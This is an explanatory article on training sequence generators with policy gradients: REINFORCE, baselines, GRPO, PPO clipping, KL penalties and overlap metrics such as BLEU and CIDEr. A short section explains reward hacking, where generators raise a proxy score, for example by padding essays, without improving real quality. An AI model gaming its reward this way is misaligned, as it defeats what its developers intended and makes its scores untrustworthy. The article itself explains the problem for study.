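# Training text and music generators by policy gradient: hand-written rewards, learned rewards, reward hacking and mode collapse

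## What it means to train a sequence generator on reward

A sequence generator is a program that writes a text, a melody or the string notation of a molecule one piece at a time. Each piece, called a token, can be a word, part of a word, a note or a single character. Today's chatbots are sequence generators, and so were the small neural networks that composed melodies in the mid-2010s. Developers first train the generator to imitate existing sequences. Many then train it again on a reward, a number that scores a finished sequence, so that high-scoring sequences become more likely. The usual method for this later stage is the policy gradient, which uses the generator's own samples to estimate how to change its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to raise the average reward.

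### Maximum-likelihood training

Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. If a melody generator gives 0.5 to an opening C, 0.2 to an E after the C and 0.1 to a G after both, the probability of the three-note melody is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

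Maximum-likelihood training raises this probability for real sequences. At every position in a corpus, the training program computes the loss −ln p(next real token, given the real tokens before it) and adjusts the parameters to lower the sum. For the melody above, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30 ≈ 4.61. If the probability of the G rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss would fall to 3.91. Researchers also call this procedure teacher forcing, because the network always receives the real tokens as input, even when it would have generated different ones.

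*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes maximum-likelihood training as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] measures how far one distribution, P, lies from another, Q. The related entropy H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) measures how spread out a single distribution is.

Suppose half the melodies in a corpus end on C and half on G, so P = (0.5, 0.5), while the generator ends on C nine times in ten, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). The entropy of P is 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. The entropy of Q is 0.325, and it would be zero if the generator always ended on C. KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, so KL(P‖Q) is 0.511 but KL(Q‖P) is 0.368. If the generator never ends on G, KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite, while KL(Q‖P) rises only to 0.693.

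Maximum-likelihood training minimises KL(P‖Q), where P is the data distribution and Q is the generator's, so it heavily penalises Q for leaving out anything that real sequences contain. Reward training often includes the reverse penalty, KL(Q‖P), where P is now the generator's starting distribution. This keeps the generator near its starting point but penalises missing outcomes much less. It still favours some spread because, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out, −KL(Q‖P) equals the entropy of Q plus the average of log P over Q's outcomes. In the example, this gives −0.368 = 0.325 − 0.693.

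### Two reasons to go beyond imitation

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, raised two objections to maximum-likelihood training. One was exposure bias, their name for the mismatch between training, when the network reads only real tokens, and generation, when it reads its own. A bad token creates a context unlike those in the corpus, which makes another error more likely, and the errors may accumulate.

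Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound from imitation learning, the study of programs that copy an expert's choices. If the average error per token is ε when the context is real, the total error over T generated tokens lies between Tε, with no accumulation, and T²ε in the worst case. For 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, the range is 1 to 100. The paper then compares the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which stood in for the expert. It describes the growth of error as near-quadratic, but the measured error was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. It was about 61% above the lower bound when the model always took the most probable token, and 39% above it when the model sampled.

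*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used a different test, in which a model continued either its own text or real text of the same length. If exposure bias were serious, the real text should have led to clearly better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with length. Using real text changed the scores by less than 1%, whereas scrambling its words changed one of the scores by 6 to 10%. Both studies can be right, since the other one measured divergence from an expert model and this one measured the quality of the resulting text, and a model can drift and still recover.

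More recent models show a related weakness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the history. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and using larger models did not fix this. "Thinking" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were not affected. These errors occur across turns rather than single tokens, but the mechanism is similar.

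Correcting exposure bias calls for training the generator on its own output, which can be done without a reward. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), for example, uses on-policy distillation, in which the generator writes completions and a teacher model supplies the target for each next token.

Ranzato and colleagues' other objection, which makes a stronger case for reward, is that maximum-likelihood training scores one token at a time, while the quality people want may belong to the whole sequence. Translation researchers, for instance, judge a system by BLEU, a metric based on the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human reference. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) noted that networks of the time could write text with correct spelling and punctuation that changed topic so fast it made almost no sense. The networks also wrote melodies that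 wandered without a theme, and they tended to repeat the same token. Forty repeats of a note make a bad melody, even though each one may be a plausible next note.

### Why a sampled token blocks the gradient

The direct way to train a generator on a score for whole outputs is to calculate how the score changes with each of the generator's parameters. This is possible for image generators when the score comes from a neural network. Pixel values are continuous, so the chain rule gives the effect of each pixel on the score and of each parameter on each pixel. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion this way in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. With a network that rates images for beauty as the reward, they maximised the score more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement-learning methods did.

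Text offers no such path. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *SeqGAN* (2016) that the vocabulary probably has no token for a slight change to a word.

The obstacle is the random draw that picks each note. Suppose the generator gives C a probability of 0.50 and G the rest. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes C if the number is below 0.50. If the number is 0.30, it writes C. With the same random number, raising the probability of C to 0.51 still produces C, so the score stays the same and the gradient through that output is zero. The output would change only if the random number were between 0.50 and 0.51, and then the note would jump from G to C.

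The average reward over many draws changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. If C earns a reward of 1 and G earns 0, raising the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.51. The policy gradient estimates the slope of this average from samples and the value of each reward. It doesn't require the reward's derivative, so the reward can be any program that returns a number.

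Goodfellow listed two ways around the obstacle besides the policy gradient: replace the draw with a smooth approximation, or generate continuous values and decode them into tokens afterwards. *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared methods and found that those that avoided an explicit draw seldom produced readable text.

### Generation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning studies an agent that observes a state, chooses an action and receives rewards. When a generator writes a sequence, the state is the list of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the generator gives each possible next token. An episode is one whole sequence, and in the simplest setup the only reward arrives at its end. The next state is always the old list with the new token appended, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

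A generator that starts at random would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding, because there are so many possible sequences. Ranzato and colleagues assumed a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which allows between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ sequences, so they started with a network that was already competent from maximum-likelihood training. For this reason, reward training usually follows maximum-likelihood training and seldom replaces it. Lu and colleagues observe that maximum-likelihood training itself amounts to reinforcement learning on real sequences with a reward fixed at 1 for every step. In reward training, the generator produces the sequences and their scores vary.

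The reward can come from three sources. A hand-written reward is a formula, rule or program, such as BLEU, which Ranzato and colleagues used for translation. A rating model, which many papers call a reward model, is a network that developers train on human ratings or comparisons and then keep fixed. In the standard recipe for language models, people choose the better of two answers and the network learns to predict their choices. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell real sequences from generated ones. Yu and colleagues used the discriminator's estimated probability that a sequence was real as the reward, and retrained the discriminator as the generator improved.

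### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Whatever its source, the reward stands in for something harder to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is what the developers want, from the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. Some researchers reserve the term for cases where performance on the true objective gets worse. The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reward and quality tend to rise together early in training. Harder optimisation then moves the generator towards unusual outputs that were rare in the rating model's training data, and the model's scores for these outputs may be a poor measure of quality.

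Mode collapse occurs when a generator comes to produce only a few kinds of sequence although many others would be as good. The term comes from image generation, where Goodfellow described generators that kept producing different views of the same dog. For language models, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) links it to falling entropy as the policy concentrates on a few high-reward responses. Falling entropy alone is not enough to show mode collapse, because a generator also loses entropy when it stops writing bad sequences, and a question with one correct answer leaves little room for variety.

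Reward hacking and mode collapse can each occur without the other. For example, if a rating model favours long essays, a generator could learn to pad every essay, which is reward hacking. There would be no mode collapse if it still wrote on many subjects in many styles.

Conversely, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that collapse can follow from a perfectly accurate reward. The push that each outcome receives in training is its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose outcomes A and B each have reward 1 and C has reward 0, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B have the same advantage of 0.2. But A receives a push of 0.10 and B only 0.06, so A's lead over B grows even though their rewards are equal. In an experiment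 on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a policy-gradient method now common for language models, put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus in the objective. This was not reward hacking, because the chosen region deserved its score.

Researchers do not always distinguish mode collapse from reward hacking. After long training, the image generator of Clark and colleagues produced nearly identical high-scoring pictures, and they called this reward hacking. The sameness is mode collapse, and the result is also reward hacking only if each picture is worse than its score implies. The two failures need different checks. *Evaluation Blindness*, a 2026 paper on measurement failures, points out that every output of a collapsed generator can still score well, so only a measure taken across many outputs will reveal the problem.

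### From REINFORCE to today's language models

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in 1992. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a discriminator, followed in 2014 and worked well for images. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE to train text generators on metrics for translation and summarization, and in 2016 SeqGAN combined REINFORCE with a discriminator. *Sequence Tutor* rewarded melodies for following rules of music theory while keeping the generator close to a frozen copy of itself.

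Enthusiasm for discriminators in text did not last. By the end of the decade, He and colleagues could cite several comparisons in which adversarially trained text generators did no better than those trained by maximum likelihood, or did worse. From 2019 onwards, researchers trained large language models against rating models built from human preferences, and by 2023 this practice was widespread. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train models that reason at length before they answer. The reward in this approach is hand-written, as BLEU was in 2015. A program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code.

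## Computing the policy gradient from sampled sequences

The methods that now train large language models still estimate the policy gradient with the formula behind REINFORCE. They differ mainly in how they compute the advantage from the reward and in how much they allow the policy to change on one batch of samples.

### The REINFORCE formula

Write π(y) for the probability that the generator gives to a whole sequence y, and R(y) for the reward. The expected reward J is a sum over all possible sequences:

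J = Σ π(y) R(y)

A change in the parameters alters the probabilities but not the score of any particular sequence. The gradient, written ∇, therefore acts only on π:

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Nor can a program estimate it directly by sampling, because the terms are not weighted by π. The log-derivative trick supplies the weights. The derivative of ln π is ∇π/π, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ln π(y), and

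∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y)

The policy gradient is the average of R(y) ∇ln π(y) over sequences y drawn from the generator π. To estimate it, the program draws some sequences, scores them with R, multiplies each score by the gradient of that sequence's log-probability and averages the results. R appears only as a number, so the method never needs its derivative.

The formula gives the correct slope in the two-note example from the previous section. The generator writes C with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise writes G. C earns a reward of 1 and G earns 0, so the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to p is 1. When the program draws C, the estimate is the reward of 1 times the derivative of ln p, which is 1/0.5 = 2. When it draws G, the reward is 0, so the estimate is 0. The program draws each note half the time, so the estimate averages 1.

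For a longer sequence, ln π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient is also a sum, with one term per token. Each term is what maximum-likelihood training would compute if the sampled sequence came from the training data.

### One update by hand

Suppose a generator must finish "The weather is" with one of three tokens, "sunny" (probability 0.5), "cold" (0.3) or "wet" (0.2). Only "cold" earns a reward of 1, and the generator samples it. The network's last layer outputs a number, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

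The program first subtracts a baseline from the reward. Here the baseline is the current average reward, 0.3, which leaves an advantage of 0.7. The program then computes the gradient of ln p("cold") with respect to each logit. For a softmax, where p is a token's probability, this gradient is 1 − p for the sampled token and −p for every other token, which gives −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. Multiplying these values by the advantage and a step size of 1 gives the changes to the logits, −0.35, +0.49 and −0.14.

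| Token | Old probability | Change in logit | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0.50 × e^−0.35 = 0.352 | 0.347 |
| cold | 0.30 | +0.49 | 0.30 × e^0.49 = 0.490 | 0.482 |
| wet | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.20 × e^−0.14 = 0.174 | 0.171 |

The new weights add up to 1.016, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. One sample has raised the probability of "cold" from 0.30 to about 0.48.

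If the program had drawn "sunny" instead, the advantage would have been −0.3. The update would have lowered the probability of "sunny" to 0.44 and raised that of "cold" to 0.34, even though the sample's reward was zero. In a real network, the program changes the underlying parameters, which affect the logits in every context, and it takes much smaller steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, used a learning rate of one millionth.

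### Variance and baselines

A single sample gives a noisy estimate. The true slope for the logit of "cold" is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Without a baseline, the estimate is 0.7 when the program draws "cold" and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.103. With a baseline of 0.3, the estimate is 0.49 when the program draws "cold" and 0.09 otherwise. The mean is still 0.21, but the variance falls to 0.034.

A baseline helps much more when all the rewards share an offset. If every reward were 10 points higher, the best token would be the same, but without a baseline the estimate would be either 7.7 or −3, with a variance of about 24. A baseline of 10.3 would bring the variance back to 0.034.

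Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) prove in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* that subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not bias the gradient. The baseline subtracts the average of b ∇ln π(y) from the gradient. By the log-derivative trick, this average equals b times the gradient of Σ π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The proof requires that b does not depend on the sampled action.

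One common baseline is a learned value function, often called a critic, which is a second network that predicts the final reward from the tokens so far. It can give a different baseline at every position, but it needs its own memory and training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that, in training on human preferences, a method with a critic may keep four large models loaded at once: the generator, the reference model, the critic and the rating model.

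Rennie and colleagues computed the baseline without a critic. For each image, their program also generated a caption greedily, always taking the most probable word, and used its score as the baseline. A sampled caption gained probability only if it scored higher than the greedy one, which is what the system would produce in use. Generating the greedy caption took one extra pass through the generator. On CIDEr, a metric that compares captions with human ones, their model scored 90.9 after maximum-likelihood training and 106.3 after training with the greedy baseline. The earlier method of Ranzato and colleagues, with a learned baseline, reached 104.9. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the metric, and the greedy baseline added a little more.

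The average reward of several samples for the same prompt has since displaced the greedy baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, found that a baseline of this kind gave better captions than the greedy one at no extra cost. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline for each sample is the mean reward of the others:

b_i = (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

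Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each answer's baseline is the mean reward of the other three. The correct answer has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, while each wrong one has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that leaving out a sample's own reward keeps the estimate unbiased. Using the mean of all four rewards instead gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, which are the earlier values multiplied by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of samples. This bias only shortens the step, by less than 2% with 64 samples.

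### GRPO's advantage and PPO's clipping

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the program samples a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and computes

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It gives every token of answer i the same advantage A_i and needs no critic. Without subtracting the mean, an easy question would raise the probability of nearly every sampled answer, because nearly all of them score well. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on one scale, so a question with widely spread rewards does not dominate the update.

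The division can also exaggerate small differences in reward. If a rating model scores four answers 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91, the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 0 and 1. A difference that may be noise then gets as much weight in the update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

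GRPO borrows its other safeguard from proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Sampling is expensive, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, however, the samples come from an outdated policy. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and it maximises

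min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" limits ρ to the given range and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30 at sampling time. Once it has risen above 0.36, the ratio exceeds 1.2, the expression stops growing and the token's gradient becomes zero. For a negative advantage, the push stops once the probability falls below 0.24. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an update has moved a good token the wrong way, down to 0.15 for instance, its gradient remains and can bring it back.

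Clipping prevents repeated steps on one batch from changing the policy drastically, but it does not limit the first step, because every ratio is then 1. In the worked example, clipping would have allowed the full jump from 0.30 to 0.48 and blocked only further steps on that sample. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch of samples, so the clipping in its objective had practically no effect.

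Clipping can be essential when a program does reuse samples. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average was negative because the trained policy scored far below the random one on one task.

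Language models start training with a much better policy. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on human preferences with PPO, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. A simpler REINFORCE-style method had a higher win rate than PPO in every pairing of model and dataset, by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points.

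### Credit assignment

If a 1,000-token answer earns a reward of 1, the simplest method gives all 1,000 tokens the same advantage, including tokens in a false start that the generator later corrected. The gradient estimate is still unbiased, because over many samples useless tokens appear in both good and bad answers. But each token's signal includes noise from all the others. Working out which tokens contributed to the reward is called credit assignment.

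A direct solution is to estimate the expected reward after every token by having the generator complete the sequence several times and averaging the completions' scores. Yu and colleagues did this in SeqGAN, with a discriminator as the scorer. The difference between successive averages, called the advantage, shows how much the token contributed. If two of eight completions succeed before a token is added and six of eight succeed after it, the token's advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

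A critic replaces these completions with predictions. It reads the sequence once and outputs a value for every prefix. In practice, PPO mixes these predictions with the observed reward, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix. With λ = 1, PPO uses the full observed reward and needs the critic only as a baseline. Lowering λ gives the predictions more weight, which reduces variance but adds bias from the critic's errors.

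The computation needed for one sequence of 1,000 tokens differs by orders of magnitude between methods. The figures in the table are for eight completions per prefix, all ending at the 1,000th token.

| Method | Extra tokens to generate | Sequences to score | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole sequence | None | 1 | Several samples per prompt if the baseline is a group mean |
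| Completions after every token | About 4 million | About 8,000 | None |
| Completions at the start and after every 50-token step | 84,000 | 161 | Same advantage for all tokens in a step |
| Learned critic | None | 1 | A second network to store, run and train |

The figure of 4 million is the sum of the remaining lengths, 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500, multiplied by eight. The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the length, so completing every prefix of a 20-token sentence takes only 1,520 extra tokens.

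The benefit was uncertain even for short texts. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) replaced the single score used by Ranzato and colleagues with average scores over completions of each prefix, and reported faster, more stable training. On the same kind of task, Rennie and colleagues tried a baseline that varied by position and saw no significant further gain. Their greedy baseline may already have removed much of the noise that completions would have reduced.

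In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made the method practical for large models and long answers by starting completions only at the boundaries between reasoning steps. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each iteration usually took longer than with PPO, but training needed fewer iterations and matched the best accuracy of competing methods in as little as a third of the time. The completions also showed that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success.

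Kazemnejad and colleagues also used the completions to check PPO's critics, which did little better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps. This helps explain why Ahmadian and colleagues had earlier found, by varying λ, that the reward fell steadily as training relied more on the critic. It also suggests that GRPO can compete with PPO, even though it gives every token in a sequence the same credit, because PPO's more detailed credit was often wrong.

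A developer can also train a rating model to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with GRPO, giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for the current and later steps. This produced better results than one score per answer. But the rating model needs its own training data, and its errors become errors in the reward.

### Why training starts from a maximum-likelihood model

REINFORCE learns from differences in reward among the sequences it samples. If a generator solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 64 samples has about a 0.006% chance of containing a success. Almost every group then contains only failures with equal rewards, so every advantage in it is zero. If the generator succeeds one time in ten, 99.9% of groups contain at least one success.

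Maximum-likelihood training also lowers the variance of the gradient estimate. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that a well-trained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so it effectively chooses among far fewer tokens than the vocabulary contains. They attribute much of REINFORCE's reputation for instability in text to earlier experiments that started from random or weak models.

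In early work, Ranzato and colleagues first trained only the last few words of each sentence with REINFORCE and kept the likelihood loss for the rest, then gradually moved the boundary back to the beginning. The SPIDEr paper reported that results depended heavily on this schedule. Rennie and colleagues later concluded that captioning did not need the gradual schedule, and they trained their stronger models on complete sentences from the start of the reward stage.

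### Which choices matter for large models

By 2025 there were many variants of GRPO, and papers gave contradictory advice. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested individual choices in one codebase by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The experiments started from both base models and instruction-tuned models.

Dividing by the standard deviation made training unstable when rewards were nearly uniform. On easy problems, the models soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation shrank and the advantages grew. Leaving out the division fixed this, but made little difference on hard problems, where rewards stayed mixed. The best compromise was to subtract the mean of each question's group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which rarely becomes tiny.

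GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. A token in a 1,000-token answer therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer, so a long wrong answer receives only a weak penalty per token. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives every token equal weight. This improved the base models, but the tuned models mostly did better with GRPO's averaging.

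Changes to clipping also had mixed effects. The usual limit restricts rare tokens most, because a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. The tokens that hit this limit were often connectives such as "therefore" and "but", which can open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit helped the tuned models and slowed their loss of entropy, but did little for the base models and sometimes harmed them. The best limit was 0.32 for the tuned 4-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for the 8-billion one.

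Liu and colleagues then combined just two changes, the mixed normalisation and the equal weighting of tokens, with PPO's loss and no critic. This combination beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on the base models. The result is good evidence against combining many techniques, but it comes from one model family and one subject. The tuned models gained only about 2% in accuracy from further training, so no technique could show much of an advantage on them.

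Other work has also moved towards simpler recipes. The baseline algorithm in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) is REINFORCE with a group mean and PPO's clipping, without dividing by the standard deviation. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) clips the product of ratio and advantage instead of the ratio alone, and reports higher accuracy and more efficient training on several Qwen models.

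*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) tested whether the advantage helps at all by updating the model on only one answer per question, weighted by either the raw reward or GRPO's advantage. Using the advantage made training less stable and did not improve accuracy on test problems. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar results from a similar experiment, so it adds little independent support.

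These experiments suggest that some of GRPO's success comes from using many samples rather than from its advantage formula, but they do not show that baselines are useless. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong answers have no effect and the generator only imitates its correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a method of that kind and found GRPO better, although GRPO also had graded scores from a rating model. Updating on one answer per question also discards most of what a group provides.

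### Estimating the KL term

Many training objectives subtract a KL penalty, β KL(π‖π_ref), which keeps the generator π near a reference model π_ref. The exact divergence is a sum over all possible sequences, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. Two estimates are common:

K1 = ln(π/π_ref)

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − ln(π_ref/π)

In the earlier melody example, the model gave C a probability of 0.9 and G 0.1, the reference model gave each 0.5, and the divergence was 0.368. K1 is 0.588 when the program draws C and −1.609 when it draws G, while K3 is 0.143 for C and 2.391 for G. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, both average 0.368. K3 is never negative and usually varies less when the two models are close. *DeepSeekMath* uses it in GRPO.

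*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can have an inaccurate gradient. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Differentiating the estimate ignores how changing the parameters also changes which tokens the generator will sample.

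Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with all four combinations. The table lists their results next to the slope each combination gives in the melody example, where the true slope of the divergence with respect to the probability of C is 2.20.

| Estimate and placement | Average slope in the example | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
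|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign here, so the penalty would drive the generator further from the reference model. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which still pulls the generator back towards the reference model but leads to a different compromise between reward and closeness. Tang and Munos also identify a third estimate, half the square of K1, which is biased as a measure of the divergence but gives the correct gradient when the software differentiates it.

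The difference shrinks as the two models get closer. If the generator gave C a probability of 0.55, the slopes of the two divergences would be 0.201 and 0.202. Tang and Munos likewise found little difference between K3 in the loss and a correct gradient when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that stayed near its reference. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match one with 70 billion parameters, the two models started far apart, and training with K3 in the loss made little progress.

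Shah and colleagues found a practical difference in ordinary reward training too. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss. The average relative gains for the Qwen model were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. For the Llama model, they were 16% and 4%. This β was fifty times larger than in Tang and Munos's comparison, so the penalty had more influence on the result. K1 in the reward is the better-supported choice for a developer who wants the usual penalty.

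A program can also reduce the noise in the estimate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each sampled prefix, instead of using only the token drawn. In the melody example, this calculation gives 0.368 whichever note is drawn.

Many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Liu and colleagues set it to zero in their tests. The penalty can still help in asynchronous training, where a system generates samples with an older copy of the policy while updating the current one. Shah and colleagues found that some of these runs became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

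## Writing a reward by hand

A hand-written reward may compare the output with a human example, apply the rules of a domain such as music theory, compute a property of a molecule, or check an answer against a known solution. It takes little compute to run, and anyone can read it to see what it measures. It doesn't measure qualities its author left out, so training on it can make those qualities worse.

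### Overlap with a human reference

*Bleu* (Papineni et al., 2002) introduced the metric that later became the usual reward for translation. For each n, usually from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a human reference, then takes the geometric mean of these shares. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any one reference, so repeating "the" beyond that limit doesn't raise the score. A very short candidate could still score well by including only words likely to match, so BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is below the reference length r.

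ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries that emphasizes recall. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that appear in the candidate. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines precision and recall based on its length.

The table scores three candidates against the reference "a dog runs across the wet grass". BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs.

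| Candidate | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog runs across the grass | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| a dog runs across the wet piano | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| a puppy sprints over the damp lawn | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

Overlap metrics compare wording without accounting for meaning. Two of the three metrics score the piano sentence higher than a correct sentence with one adjective missing, and all three give the accurate paraphrase the lowest score.

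*CIDEr* (2014) proposed a metric for image captions that gives rare n-grams more weight. One factor in an n-gram's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number whose references contain the n-gram. If "a" occurs in the references for all 1,000 images, its factor is ln 1 = 0, so its weight is zero. If "dog" occurs in the references for 50 of them, its factor is ln 20 ≈ 3. The score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted n-gram counts and those of each reference.

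The designers of CIDEr already worried about gaming, where a sentence that people judge poor scores highly. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes CIDEr-D, a more robust version that limits the credit for repeated n-grams and penalises differences in length. A caption six words longer than its reference keeps 61% of its score, and one twelve words longer keeps 14%.

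Chen and colleagues also scored human captions against other people's captions of the same images. The human captions got a BLEU-4 score of 0.217 with five references per image and 0.471 with 40, because there were more phrasings to match. A low score may therefore mean only that the writer chose different words from the references.

### Captions and headlines trained on a metric

In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues introduced MIXER, a method that gradually trains more of each sentence with REINFORCE. It raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on writing headlines from the first sentences of news articles, and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation. REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when training started from a randomly initialized model.

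Much of the translation gain did not need a reward. A rival method that sometimes fed the network its own previous word during likelihood training scored 20.12, about 80% of the way from the starting score to MIXER's. The same method made headlines slightly worse, so the reward accounts for all of MIXER's improvement on headlines.

The choice of reward metric mattered too. Headline generators got a BLEU score of 8.16 after maximum-likelihood training and 9.32 after MIXER training on BLEU, but only 5.80 after MIXER training on ROUGE-2. A likely reason is that extra words lower the precision that BLEU measures, but ROUGE-2 does not penalise them.

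Rennie and colleagues tested this systematically by training the same captioning model on four metrics in turn, using their greedy baseline. The fourth metric, METEOR, also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. The first row of the table gives the scores after maximum-likelihood training, and the other rows show how much each score then changed.

| Trained on | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
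|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
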